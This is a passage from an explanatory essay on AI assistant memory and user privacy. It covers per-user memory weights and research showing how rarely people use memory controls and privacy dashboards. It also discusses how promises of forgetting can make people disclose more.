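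The weights of a shared model probably matter less for self-formation than the profile does. The teacher's chats would be a tiny part of the training data, and the model would be unlikely to connect them with him. This would change if companies stored each user's memories in a small set of additional weights, a method researchers are already developing. A company could delete the whole set, but it would struggle to remove one old belief and leave the rest intact.

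### Whether people use the controls

Most of these controls protect only people who use them. In Dash and colleagues' data, 25 of the 65 donors with saved memories had made at least one explicit request about what ChatGPT should remember or forget, though the search may have missed some requests. Feng and colleagues cite research showing that smart speaker owners made little use of mute buttons and recording histories.

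People who see the record don't necessarily change it. For *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021), Florian Farke and colleagues had 153 people look through My Activity, Google's service for reviewing and deleting records. The amount of detail surprised them, but afterwards they tended to worry less about data collection and see more benefit in it. Only a quarter said they would change any settings or behaviour. Dorri and Zwick similarly predict that transparency will increase trust even if the company's advantage in memory remains large. They count this as a benefit, but Pettit could reply that people who feel reassured are just as dependent on the company as before. If few users change their settings, a default such as Gemini's 18-month limit will affect far more of them than an optional control.

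There is some evidence that a promise to forget makes people less guarded. In selfie experiments that Reto Hofstetter, Roland Rüppell and Leslie John ran for *Temporary sharing prompts unrestrained disclosures that leave lasting negative impressions* (2017), people were more willing to take a photo if it would disappear after viewing, and their photos were less inhibited. This fits Cox and colleagues' finding that people were sometimes more comfortable with a chatbot that promised to forget them. However, viewers kept their bad impressions of the selfies after the photos were gone. An assistant could forget more thoroughly than a human viewer, but only if the company can keep its promise. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was under orders to keep what people typed in ChatGPT's temporary chats, where they may have said more than they otherwise would have.
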